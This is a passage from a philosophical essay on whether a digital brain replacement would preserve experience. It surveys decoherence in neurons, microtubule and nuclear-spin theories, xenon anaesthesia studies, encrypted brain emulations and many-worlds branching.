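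The emulation fails if separate classical programs emulate the two sides without communicating. Suppose a data centre in Oslo emulates the patient and her particle, while another in Lima emulates her partner and his particle. However many instructions and random numbers the two centres share beforehand, their score will not exceed 2.

Communication solves the problem, but light takes about 37 milliseconds to travel from Oslo to Lima. If both players are emulated, the programs can pause until the message arrives, and nobody inside the emulation will notice, just as nobody notices the delays in Marchal's dovetailer. If the partner is a real person in Lima with a real particle, the Oslo program cannot wait for that person's data and still answer in time. If a program that makes up readings replaced a detector, a real patient's readings would therefore no longer match the rest of the world, however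 realistic they seemed.

Ding and Sabry describe one way around this limit. If the questions are known in advance, the programs can be given prearranged answers that score 4 without communicating during the round. Nobody can do this with real experimenters who choose their questions freely. But a programmer who controlled the emulated experimenters' choices could fake any Bell result by classical means, so a high score inside an emulation would not show its inhabitants that anything around them was entangled.

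### When a single photon reaches experience

A quantum event can sometimes determine whether a person sees something. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested whether people can see a single photon. They shone a laser into a crystal that occasionally turned one photon into two. When a camera detected one of the pair, the researchers knew the other might be heading for a volunteer's eye, but a photon reached the eye in only about one in five of these cases.

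Each of the three volunteers sat in the dark for about 40 minutes before the trials began. In each trial, the volunteer heard two tones 0.8 seconds apart. A photon might arrive with one of them, chosen at random, and the volunteer had to say which. The crystal usually produced nothing, so Tinsley and colleagues kept only the 2,420 trials, out of 30,767, in which the camera had registered exactly one photon.

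The volunteers were right in 51.6 per cent of these, barely better than guessing and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even a perfect observer would have scored only about 53 per cent, because photons get lost on the way to the eye and inside it, and only about 6 per cent of the selected trials should have produced any signal in the retina. In the 242 trials in which the volunteers felt most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand such experiments. They also did better, at 56 per cent, when the camera had registered another photon within the previous ten seconds, as if the earlier photon had made their vision more sensitive for a while.

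Studies disagree about how few photons people can detect. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* reports that estimates of the smallest detectable number of absorbed photons range from a few to several tens. It also cites work with a single-photon source that concluded that people detected hardly any of the signals from single photons. The result of Tinsley and colleagues needs repeating because it came from only three volunteers and depended heavily on their confident answers. The exact threshold matters little for a digital replacement, because quantum chance also affects whether the retina absorbs five photons or none.

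Suppose one of the volunteers has had her brain replaced but still has her own eyes. A cell in her retina absorbs the photon, or fails to, just as before. The computer has to respond to the faint signal as her brain would have, which includes missing it about as often. It does not have to share any entanglement with the photon in the camera, because by the no-signalling theorem nothing done to that photon can change her chance of seeing the flash. Tinsley and colleagues used the camera afterwards to choose which trials to count, which did not affect what the volunteers saw.

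Suppose the engineers also replace her eyes with a random-number generator that reports flashes at the right average rate. She would see flashes as often as before, but they would no longer match the camera's record. Random signals from outside have to come through a real detector, because they may be correlated with what other people observe.

Random events inside the brain are easier to replace. Mitra (2018) argues in *Entangled states considered as physical representations of classical algorithms* that decoherence acts much faster than the brain processes information, so a pseudo-random generator (a program whose output looks random) can replace any quantum randomness in the process. This is right as long as nothing outside the skull holds a usable record of the events' outcomes.

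### What has to carry over

A digital replacement must respond to incoming signals with the same probabilities as the brain would have. It must also start with the brain's memories, so that its memories match the world as well as the brain's did. It does not have to reproduce the brain's existing entanglement with the air, the light and the kitchen, because that entanglement carries no signals to the brain and losing it makes no difference to anything the patient could say or do.

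Mitra suggests a reason why entanglement might matter to experience anyway. He is concerned with the puzzle behind Maudlin's argument, that running a program seems to depend on what a machine *would* have done with different data. A definite experience, he argues, is compatible with a vast number of detailed states of the brain, because people are aware of patterns and not of the many parts that make them up. If **b** is one of these detailed states and *E*(**b**) is the matching state of everything else, the person's condition is the entangled sum

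Σ |**b**⟩|*E*(**b**)⟩

Mitra reads this sum as a table of how the brain's program responds to different inputs, because the surroundings contain traces of the brain's past states. The physical state at a single moment then includes what the program would have done given other inputs. He proposes that awareness *is* this correlation between the brain and its surroundings.

The proposal depends on the many-worlds interpretation, since every term in the sum has to be real. Mitra also accepts that the table shows only part of the program. Even if he is right, the surgeon's patient has little to worry about. Her computer decoheres as a brain does, so it has the same kind of correlations with its surroundings. Mitra's account requires a machine to be entangled with its surroundings in a suitable pattern, but not to have the particular entanglement that her old brain had.

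The argument so far assumes that the brain's working records are classical, meaning that the surroundings have already decohered them by the time the brain uses them. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) treats whether quantum mechanics sets interesting limits on scanning, copying and predicting a brain as an unsolved scientific question. If some records were entangled with one another and well shielded from everything else, they would still be correlated in the complementary test. Replacing them with separate classical bits would then lose a correlation that the brain might have been using. A single program could still reproduce the effects of that correlation by computing the joint state of all those records, but the number of amplitudes would double with each additional two-state record.

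## Whether the brain uses entanglement in its own workings

If the brain held shielded, entangled records and used their correlations, engineers could match the behavior of each part separately and still change the behavior of the whole. Suppose one neuron on the left of your brain and one on the right each hold such a record, and each releases a chemical signal when its record gives 1. An engineer who studies each neuron alone finds that it releases the signal half the time, at random, and replaces it with a chip that does the same. But the two records always agreed, so a third neuron that fires only when both signals arrive fired half the time before the replacement. With two independent chips, it fires a quarter of the time.

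Giving both chips the same list of random numbers would fix this. But the list could fail if each neuron's inputs determined which test it performed on its record. The neurons would then be like the players in Oslo and Lima, whose entangled particles can beat any prearranged plan, and the chips replacing them would have to communicate. That is easy inside one skull, because light crosses 15 centimetres in half a nanosecond and a neuron takes up to a millisecond to fire. The chips could exchange many messages, or consult a central computer, before either had to act. Bell's theorem therefore doesn't prevent engineers from replacing the parts of a single brain, although the chips may need connections where the brain has no nerve fibres.

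An ordinary computer would have enough computing power to track the joint state of a few dozen such records but not, in general, of several hundred. For that many, the engineers would need a quantum computer. Either machine would reproduce only what the brain does. Someone who thinks experience depends on entanglement itself could say that an ordinary computer calculates the brain's entanglement without physically having it.

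### How fast a firing neuron decoheres

The physicist Max Tegmark made the best-known estimate of how long a superposition could last in a brain. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, modelled a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions cross the membrane when a neuron fires, so in the superposition each ion is both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. A water molecule at body temperature has a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, which is so much smaller that a single collision reveals which side an ion is on. If *N* ions are in superposition and each undergoes collisions at a rate Λ, the superposition lasts about

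τ = 1/(*N*Λ)

Tegmark calculated that collisions with water or other ions would make a neuron decohere in 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and that the electrical influence of nearby ions would do so in 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. He puts the time a neuron takes to fire at 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds, and the timescale of thought and speech at 10⁻² to 1 second. Even an imaginary neuron that fired by moving one ion would decohere in 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

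He also argues that no undiscovered quantum process could make consciousness quantum if different experiences correspond to different patterns of firing, since the process would decohere as soon as it affected the neurons. This shows that its results would reach the neurons in classical form. It doesn't show that nothing quantum happened beforehand, because a quantum computer also delivers its answers as ordinary bits. Anyone who thinks the brain computes with entanglement therefore needs a part that stays isolated while it works and affects neurons only afterwards. (Aaronson's concern about copying brains does not depend on finding one.)

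### Penrose and Hameroff on microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that this part is the *microtubule*, a hollow tube about 24 nanometres across that helps a cell keep its shape. Its walls consist of a protein called tubulin. In their theory, *orchestrated objective reduction*, many tubulins enter an entangled superposition of different shapes. Penrose thinks that gravity makes such a superposition collapse by itself after a time

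*t* = ħ/*E*

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and *E* is the gravitational energy of separating the two arrangements of mass. Each collapse is a moment of experience. The more tubulins take part, the sooner the collapse comes. According to the review by Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Penrose and Hameroff first set *t* at 25 milliseconds, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. In 2014 they began to use 10⁻⁷ seconds, which requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in ten thousand of those in the brain.

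Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds. He modelled an electrical disturbance that moves along the tube and is in two places at once, at least a tube's width apart. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accept that firing neurons decohere too quickly, but say he modelled the wrong thing. In their theory, a tubulin's two states differ only by a shift in its atomic nuclei of about the width of a nucleus, some ten million times less than the distance he used. In his formula the lifetime is inversely proportional to that distance, so this change alone would lengthen it to about 10⁻⁶ seconds. They also treat tubulin as a pair of opposite charges instead of a single net charge, and account for water weakening electric forces, which gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. If a gel of the protein actin surrounds the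 microtubules and keeps the nearby water ordered, they calculate 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, which is long enough to matter for thought.

They also object that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions decay faster as the temperature falls, although quantum devices usually need cold. But their own corrected formula does the same, and *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a mistake in how they treated the temperature regime. Michael Wiest, a neuroscientist who supports the theory, points out in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, whereas a living cell constantly uses energy, which might sustain a quantum state.

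The two states differ only by a tiny shift, so the surroundings are slow to distinguish them and the superposition lasts longer. But the shift is about a hundred thousand times smaller than an atom, and it is hard to see how a neuron could respond to it. The longest estimate also depends on the gel isolating the microtubules as well as Hagan and his co-authors suppose.

Experiments on microtubules outside the body have found some quantum effects, but on a much smaller scale than the theory needs. When researchers excited microtubules with light, the energy spread about 6.6 nanometres along them, which Ma and Wang consider hard to explain classically. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that the anaesthetic etomidate reduced this distance to 5.6 nanometres and isoflurane reduced it to 5.8. A single tubulin is about 8 nanometres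 long, so the energy typically travelled less than the length of one tubulin, whereas the theory needs a joint state of billions of them.

If the collapses only produced random results with the usual quantum probabilities, a quantum computer could reproduce their effects on behaviour. But Penrose argues that human understanding goes beyond any algorithm and that collapse makes this possible. If he is right, an ordinary computer could not replace the microtubules, and neither could a quantum computer, which can compute only what an ordinary computer eventually could. The engineers would need a device that collapsed in the same way as the microtubules.

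### Drugs that act on microtubules

If anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay their effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats with epothilone B, which belongs to a class of cancer drugs. They put each rat in a chamber with 4 per cent isoflurane, an anaesthetic, and timed how long it took until the rat could no longer right itself within 30 seconds of being turned on its back. After the drug, this took 69 seconds longer on average (*p* = 0.0016), and seven of the eight rats had longer average times. The researchers timing the rats didn't know which ones had received the drug.

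Every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, which weakens the design because rats can become tolerant of isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance would add about 40 seconds at most, but four rats that had received no drug also slowed by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions. When the team removed eight outlying measurements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might explain most or all of the remaining difference.

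Other studies make it more likely that the effect is real. Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated the result with other microtubule drugs. An earlier study of breast cancer patients, which Khan and colleagues cite, gives weaker support. Patients who had received taxanes, which also stabilise microtubules, needed more opioid painkillers for their surgery than other patients, but not significantly more anaesthetic. Microtubules may well play some part in anaesthesia, but none of these experiments tests whether that part is quantum. Microtubules carry materials around the neuron and influence its firing, so a drug that stabilises them could change how the neuron responds through classical processes. Wiest answers that isoflurane's known effect on synapses does not seem to involve microtubules, but other classical processes could still explain the results, and an ordinary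 chip could reproduce any of them.

### Fisher on nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher looks for isolation inside the atom. Some atomic nuclei have *spin*, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets, and the nucleus of phosphorus has just two spin states. According to *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), nuclei with more spin states decohere faster because electric fields disturb them as well as magnetic ones. Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, proposes that neurons use phosphorus spins as follows:

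1. When cells break down ATP, they release pairs of linked phosphate groups. An enzyme splits each pair, and the two phosphates separate with their phosphorus spins entangled.
2. The phosphates combine with calcium to form *Posner molecules*, Ca₉(PO₄)₆, which protect the spins for a long time. Phosphates from one pair can end up in different molecules, which are then entangled.
3. Neurons take in Posner molecules from outside when they recycle the membrane of the packets that hold their chemical signals.
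4. Inside a neuron, two Posner molecules may bind, depending on their spins. If they then dissolve, they release calcium, which prompts the neuron to send more signals.
5. Because molecules in different neurons are entangled, the neurons' firing becomes correlated.

This proposal avoids Tegmark's objection because the spins stay isolated until the molecules bind, after which everything can be classical. But it involves many steps, and the entanglement has to survive all of them. *Can biological quantum networks solve NP-hard problems?* (2019) suggests that Fisher's process might change the rates at which neurons respond, but would hardly amount to quantum computing.

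If entanglement changes only the rates of chemical reactions, an ordinary computer can reproduce its effect. If the correlations themselves matter, the memory needed depends on how many molecules share a joint state. A Posner molecule contains six phosphorus nuclei, so describing their spins takes 2⁶ = 64 amplitudes. Eight molecules in one joint state take about 3 × 10¹⁴, and fifty take about 10⁹⁰, which no ordinary computer could store. A quantum computer with 300 reliable qubits could represent the fifty directly. If the spins were entangled only in separate pairs, an ordinary computer would need four amplitudes for each pair. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) works out which tasks the molecules could perform in principle, but it sometimes assumes complete control over them, so it does not settle how much entanglement a real brain would use.

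Gradual replacement would be harder than replacing the whole brain at once, because the first chip would have living neighbours whose Posner molecules were entangled with those of the neuron it replaced. The chip would have to take in real molecules and let them bind, or store their spins in a quantum memory, since a purely digital chip has nothing that can stay entangled with the neighbours' molecules.

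### Xenon with and without spin

Xenon, a chemically inert gas, is an anaesthetic. Its nine stable isotopes differ slightly in weight and are almost identical chemically, but only two have nuclear spin. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li and colleagues divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different isotope, together with 0.5 per cent isoflurane. They measured the xenon concentration at which half the mice could no longer right themselves. It was 15 and 16 per cent for the two isotopes without spin, and 22 and 23 per cent for the two with spin.

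From these results, Li and colleagues calculated that xenon alone would require concentrations of 70 and 72 per cent without spin, and 99 and 105 per cent with it. The last figure is impossible at normal pressure, which shows how far the calculation goes beyond the measurements. They suggest that xenon with spin may take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract its own effect.

Other explanations need no quantum state spread across the brain. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* attributes the difference to chemical reactions in which two electrons have linked spins and a nearby magnetic nucleus alters the products. In *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, Wang and Ozturk (2026) object that nobody has found such reactions where anaesthetics act. They propose instead that xenon with spin passes differently through biological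 molecules that exist in only one of two mirror-image forms. Their model reproduces the mouse results without long-range entanglement, but they do not identify the molecules responsible. They also warn that small amounts of xenon might weaken isoflurane by competing with it for the same site. They add that every interpretation depends on whether the result can be reproduced, which they still considered unresolved in May 2026.

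Even a confirmed result would not show that the brain uses entanglement, because a single magnetic nucleus can alter a chemical process by itself. It also would not mean that a digital replacement had to contain nuclear spins, because the engineers could add a sensor for xenon, as they could for the alcohol in Dennett's story.

### Disputed signals from a brain scanner

The most direct claim to have detected entanglement in a living human brain comes from experiments with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which uses the nuclear spins in the body's water. In 2022 Kerskens and Pérez reported results from an unusual scanning method designed to isolate signals from entangled spins. According to Wiest, they found a signal that resembled the brain's electrical response to each heartbeat. The signal differed between sleep and waking, and a follow-up study found that it correlated with performance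 on a short-term memory test. Kerskens and Pérez inferred that an entangled state in the brain was acting on the spins in the water.

Another researcher has challenged this interpretation. Wiest replies that the critic offered no classical explanation of the signal, but establishing entanglement requires evidence that no classical process could produce the signal. The signal's link with waking is also weak evidence about consciousness, since heartbeat, breathing and blood flow all change during sleep. Even if the spins in the water were entangled, someone would still have to show that neurons respond to the entanglement before concluding that a replacement must reproduce it.

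### Linking a brain to a quantum computer

A more ambitious test would add entanglement to a brain and ask what the person experiences. In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) propose that experience arises whenever a superposition forms, not when it collapses. Neven leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, and his co-authors include Christof Koch, an advocate of integrated information theory. The group leaves out Penrose's gravitational collapse because early laboratory searches have found no sign of it. They also argue that if collapse produced experience in every part of an entangled system, someone could send Morse code faster than light by measuring one part to cause experiences in another.

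The main experiment that Neven and colleagues propose would connect a person's brain to a quantum computer so that entanglement could spread between them. If the quantum system in the brain has *N* distinguishable states and the one in the computer has *M*, the joint system has *N* × *M*. They predict that the person would have richer experiences, which would take more bits to describe than those reported without the link.

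Such a report would be hard to interpret. By the no-signalling theorem, entanglement that already exists between the brain and the computer cannot change what the person is likely to say. Only an influence that travels through the link can change that, and ordinary electrodes in the visual cortex can already produce new sensations. A fair test would need a comparison link that affected the brain in the same way without entangling it, and if the match were perfect, the person's reports would be the same with either link. The experiment could show that a brain can exchange quantum information with a machine and use it, but not that entanglement produces experience.

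Neven and his co-authors suggest a simpler experiment first. Researchers would connect two qubits (the two-state units of a quantum computer) only through a piece of biological material, such as a microtubule, a neuron or a small cluster of laboratory-grown brain tissue. If the qubits became entangled, the material must have carried the entanglement and could not be purely classical. This would not show that brains use entanglement.

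The programme's designers describe only one part of it, the mouse experiment with xenon, as already done to some extent. That experiment came before the proposal, and they planned to repeat it on laboratory-grown brain tissue and on fruit flies. In May 2026 Google announced $10 million for quantum research in the life sciences at five universities, including the University of Arizona. Neven (2026), in *Our new initiative to apply quantum science and AI*, cautions that results will take time. The Arizona team will study xenon isotopes, according to Phoenix Bioscience Core's *Google selects U of A for quantum research group* (2026). Entangling a brain with a quantum computer remains far beyond current technology, according to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*.

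If the conjecture is right, an ordinary computer might do everything your brain does without ever being conscious, whereas a quantum computer might be conscious. But superpositions also form constantly in the electrons of an ordinary chip, so Neven and his co-authors have to explain why they combine into a person's experience in a brain but not in a chip. Their answer is that entanglement unifies experience. Their case against the chip therefore depends on the brain having large entangled states, which nobody has yet shown.

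## Whether experience can depend on distant systems

Even if the brain doesn't use entanglement to compute, its atoms are entangled with the air in the room and with light that left through the window long ago. Someone could hold that your experience depends on this entanglement, even though it plays no part in how your brain functions. Replacing your brain would then destroy something your experience depended on, and nobody watching you afterwards would see any sign of the loss.

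### The locality argument

Suppose that a photon bounces off your forehead and out of the window, and that a physicist in another city catches it and measures it. There is a short argument that this cannot matter to you in any way that shows:

1. What you can notice, remember, say or do at any moment depends only on the physical state of your brain and body and on the signals that reach them.
2. By the no-signalling theorem, nothing the physicist does to the photon changes that state unless an ordinary signal travels from her to you.
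3. So her measurement makes no difference to what you can notice, remember, say or do.
4. If her measurement changed your experience, the change could therefore never show in anything you did.

Premise 2 is as secure as quantum theory. How secure premise 1 is depends on what "notice" means. If noticing a change means forming a belief that could affect your memory or speech, then noticing is a process in your brain, and the premise is hard to doubt. If it only means that your experience becomes different, the premise assumes that experience is local, which is the point in dispute. With the first meaning, which avoids this assumption, the argument concludes that a dependence on distant systems would be undetectable, but such a dependence could still exist.

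Ruling out the possibility that a distant measurement changes someone's experience takes a further premise, for instance that two situations can differ in experience only if the difference could affect what the person believes or remembers. Chalmers relied on a similar premise when he argued that you would notice your red experience turning blue. Block and Schwitzgebel doubt that introspection is so reliable, but in the cases they discuss, something in the head has changed, and they can explain why introspection misses it. A distant measurement changes nothing in the head, so anyone who thinks it alters experience has to accept an introspective error that no mechanism explains.

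### Local and global supervenience

Philosophers state the missing premise in terms of *supervenience*. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without some difference in the second. Chalmers distinguishes *local* from *global* supervenience in *The Conscious Mind*. Shape supervenes locally on physical properties, because any two physically identical objects have the same shape. Value does not, since a perfect replica of the *Mona Lisa* is worth less than the original. But value may supervene globally, which would mean that if two universes were physically identical, each painting would be worth the same in both.

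If experience depended on distant entangled partners, it would supervene globally but not locally. Two brains in the same reduced state could then differ in experience because of something far away. Dretske's view has the same form, except that experience depends on the past instead of on distant systems.

Chalmers thinks that experience supervenes locally. He points to hallucinations and illusions, which suggest that the brain's internal structure is directly responsible for experience and that the surroundings affect it only by changing that structure. Hallucinations are good evidence that you can have an experience as of a dagger with no dagger there. They are weaker evidence that experience doesn't depend on entanglement, because a hallucinating brain is as entangled with the room as any other. More usefully, he says in a note that it is hard to see what could count as evidence for a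 purely global dependence.

Global supervenience by itself is also a very weak claim. It allows a universe exactly like ours except that it has one extra molecule in Saturn's rings and nobody in it is conscious. Jaegwon Kim argued that such a relation does not make the mind depend on the physical in the way materialists want. Paull and Sider (1992), in *In Defense of Global Supervenience*, argue that his objections fail. Whoever is right, global supervenience does not guarantee that a patient's experience will be preserved, because it covers only physically identical universes and the operation makes this one different. It also gives her no reason to think she will lose her experience. To give her one, someone would have to propose a specific law by which distant facts affect experience.

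Integrated information theory contains a law of roughly this kind. When two systems overlap, only the one with the higher Φ can be conscious. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, imagines neuroscientists who connect the conscious part of your brain to a larger system with a higher Φ, while ensuring that your part receives the same signals as it would have otherwise. That part keeps working exactly as before, but according to the theory it is no longer conscious. He compares being conscious, on this view, to being the most attractive person at a party, which you can stop being because someone else arrives.

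If the theory is true, you could also learn about the universe by introspection, because knowing that you are conscious would let you infer that no larger system containing you has a higher Φ. Blackmon thinks these results are unacceptable and would allow overlapping systems to both be conscious, though a supporter of the theory could accept the results. But Φ measures how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, so even under this law an escaped photon does not influence your experience.

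### An encrypted brain and its missing key

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (2025), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, applies the locality argument to a computer. Her example uses *fully homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling them.

*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, by Wegloop and Vach, gives a toy example of computing on encrypted data. The key is a secret number, say 3. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, you add a multiple of the key, so one 1 might become 10 and another 16. To decrypt, you divide by the key and keep the remainder. A computer without the key can multiply 10 by 16 to get 160. Dividing 160 by 3 leaves 1, the correct answer to 1 × 1. Any program can be built from additions, subtractions and multiplications like this one, though secure schemes are far more elaborate.

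Taylor, who credits the original thought experiment to Aaronson, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A computer running a brain emulation can be conscious.
2. It can still be conscious if the emulation runs in encrypted form with the key close by.
3. Moving the key one centimetre further away does not affect its consciousness, and neither does repeating the move until the key is a light year away.
4. Destroying the distant key does not affect its consciousness either.
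5. So an encrypted emulation can be conscious when no key to it exists anywhere.

For step 2, she imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers so that the work gets done without anyone experiencing it. The decrypted results might include essays about consciousness, and she doubts that encryption could have removed the experience behind them. Step 3 involves about a billion billion moves. If experience ended along the way, either one centimetre would end it or it would fade with distance. In both cases, the results would be the same once someone brought the key back.

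Taylor supports step 4 with an intuition about locality. She asks whether her consciousness could depend directly on events a light year away that she cannot observe. If the dependence affected her behaviour, it would allow communication faster than light. If it did not, it would raise the same problems as *zombies*, imaginary physical duplicates of people that have no experience. This argument has the same gap as the one about the photon, and Taylor notes that someone could reject the step by treating consciousness as a non-local property. The intuition is still strong here because the computer runs the program without using the key, which is as idle as the pieces of metal that Maudlin hung between Olympia's motionless gears.

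A commenter suggested that distance might matter if two entangled quantum computers, far apart, carried out one computation together. Each machine alone would give only random results, and someone would have to bring the two together to read the answer. The commenter wasn't sure that anyone could build this, and Taylor agreed that non-locality would be essential to such a computation. The case is not a counterexample to the locality argument, which is about a person whose thoughts and reports come from one place.

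The rest of Taylor's argument is about knowledge. The encrypted mind would know what it was experiencing, but someone who knew everything about the computer's physical state could not work this out in any practical amount of time. She concludes that, in this sense, mind exceeds physics, and she sees three ways to make sense of it:

- Nobody could work out the experience efficiently, even from complete knowledge of reality.
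- Whatever underlies the physical world has more computing power than any physical computer, and that power is enough to work it out.
- Reality contains information that physics omits, perhaps about high-level patterns, and this information makes the experience easy to work out.

Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive and thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems. Either the second or the third would make strict physicalism false. She admits she doesn't know what to think.

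One of Taylor's readers objected with the example of a rainbow. The state of the air and the light determines how a rainbow looks to you, but perhaps no computer could efficiently calculate its appearance from a list of every particle, and nobody concludes from this that rainbows are beyond physics. Taylor replied that it is unclear whether the rainbow is really so hard to calculate, and that if it is, it raises the same puzzle. She expects experiences to come from some reasonably efficient process, so she wants to know where that process takes place.

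The reader seems to be right about what follows. Taylor assumes early on that the physical state determines the mental state, and encryption does not change that. The computer also carries out every step of the emulation, though the outsider lacks a way to translate it. Her argument about the key still holds even if her three-way choice fails.

### One computation with two meanings

Wegloop and Vach draw a very different conclusion from encryption. Suppose the key in the toy example is 5 instead of 3. The number 10 now decrypts to 0, 16 still decrypts to 1, and their product, 160, decrypts to 0. The same multiplication has therefore calculated 1 × 1 for someone whose key is 3 and 0 × 1 for someone whose key is 5.

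A single encrypted file can provably hold any two messages of equal length, each recovered with a different key. One key might give a video of someone asking "What is your name?", and the other a video of a cat playing with yarn. A computer runs an emulated person on the encrypted file once. The output decrypts to a reply to the question under the first key and to a reaction to the cat under the second. If matching a person's behaviour is enough to match the person's experience, the run must produce both the experience of hearing the question and that of watching the cat. But if experience depends only on the program and its data, the run produces only one experience, because it has one program and one set of data.

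Someone could avoid the contradiction by saying that the data's origin matters. Wegloop and Vach reply that the same file might have come from a random number generator, so nobody would know which origin produced the intended experience. They conclude that a computer cannot simulate a particular experience, but they allow that copying the physical process in a brain might reproduce one.

A better functionalist answer is that the run contains two computations, one in the remainders after division by 3 and the other in the remainders after division by 5, and that neither affects the other. There could then be two subjects with one experience each, just as one chip can run two programs. Wegloop and Vach consider a similar reply and object that it would imply that experience is everywhere. In a shaken box of sand, someone could always pick out grains whose positions happened to encode the input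 at one moment and the output at a later one. But that choice of grains fits only one run and would almost certainly fail with a different input. The encrypted computations would respond correctly to any input, using keys fixed in advance. Requiring a system to respond correctly to different inputs therefore excludes the sand but not the two emulated people.

### Branches of a many-worlds universe

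Entanglement with the surroundings matters more in Hugh Everett's many-worlds theory. If a record in your brain is in a superposition of having registered a flash and not having registered it, the theory implies that one observer saw the flash and another did not.

The surroundings help to explain why neither observer sees a blur of the two outcomes. The record's reduced state is the same for a mixture of |0⟩ and |1⟩ as for a mixture of |+⟩ and |−⟩, so by itself it does not favour definite records over superpositions. The traces that the record leaves in the surrounding air and tissue do favour definite records, and they keep the two observers from interfering with each other. An Everettian could therefore say that you have a definite experience only because of how your brain is related to other things. This is the best case for making experience depend on entanglement, because the entanglement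 helps to explain why the experience is definite.

On Chalmers's account, the surroundings matter less, because entanglement with them separates observers but does not produce their experiences. He holds that experience arises wherever a system carries out the right computation. Suppose a brain in state *P* does so, and another brain is in a superposition of *P* and other, clearly distinct states. The equation that governs quantum systems is linear, so the *P* component changes just as it would have alone. The superposed brain therefore still carries out the computation, and someone still has the experience. Other ways of dividing up the superposition might correspond to other minds, but he thinks only the components that decoherence picks out are likely to have enough structure to be persons.

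Even an Everettian who gives entanglement a larger role in experience needs only the traces the brain leaves as it disturbs the matter around it. A physicist who later manipulates one escaped photon cannot merge the branches again while all the other traces remain.

A distant measurement could still affect you if it split you in two. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), assume that when branching happens anywhere, it happens everywhere. A measurement in Lima would immediately produce two identical copies of someone in Oslo, each of whom could wonder which copy she was. They grant that this may cause discomfort. Adrian Kent, in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* (2014), asks why there should be two observers when the person in Oslo has not interacted with anything. He also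 objects that the splitting would spread faster than light. Observers in relative motion would disagree about whether the thoughts she had during a period of about 74 milliseconds came before or after the split. That period is twice the time light takes to travel from Lima to Oslo.

Other Everettians hold that branching is local and reaches her only when a physical influence does. According to *Realism and the Inequivalence of the Two Quantum Pictures* (2025), they still disagree about whether this view works, because something must match each version of the person in Oslo with the right version of the person in Lima.

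In *Snakes on a Hyper-Plane*, Norsen (2026) traces the difficulty to the joint state. When one of two entangled particles interacts with a measuring device, neither particle's reduced state changes, but the state of the pair does, just as it did when an air molecule interacted with the brain record.

Alyssa Ney compares this to the death of Socrates, which instantly made his wife Xanthippe a widow, however far away she was, without doing anything to her. Norsen answers that Xanthippe became a widow only because Socrates himself had changed, whereas here the pair changes without a change in either particle. He suspects that this counts as a faster-than-light influence but does not claim to have settled the question.

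If he is right, there is a physical change, partly in your head, that a theory of experience could appeal to. But none of these Everettian views implies that this change affects what experience is like. Even if a distant measurement splits you immediately, both copies have the experience you would have had anyway.

A theorem about observers offers another way to give up locality. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, explain a version by Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel. An artificial mind running on a quantum computer measures one of two entangled particles. An experimenter then either asks what it saw or runs the whole computation backwards, erasing the observation, and measures the particle in a different way. Quantum theory predicts results that conflict with the following assumptions taken together:

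- A free choice has no connection with events outside its future light cone, the region that light from it could reach.
- Every thought depends on a physical process in a bounded region of space and time.
- My thoughts are absolutely real, and so are those of anyone who shows at least my level of intelligence.

The theorem also assumes that engineers could build such a mind and a large enough quantum computer. Someone could respond by denying that thoughts depend on a bounded region, but Everettians don't need to, since they can say that the mind's observation is real only relative to a branch. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) restates the assumption about other minds in terms of conscious thoughts and adds that the mind must be honest, because a program could answer questions about its measurements at random. The experiment requires running a mind backwards, which nobody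 can do to a brain or an ordinary computer once the air carries traces of its records.

### Whether a digital replacement would branch in the same way

If the many-worlds theory is true, a computer in the patient's skull branches much as her brain did. When a detector registers a photon in one branch and misses it in another, the computer's memory differs between the branches, and its surroundings soon hold traces of that difference. Chalmers's argument about superpositions applies directly to the computer, because the argument covers anything that carries out the right computation.

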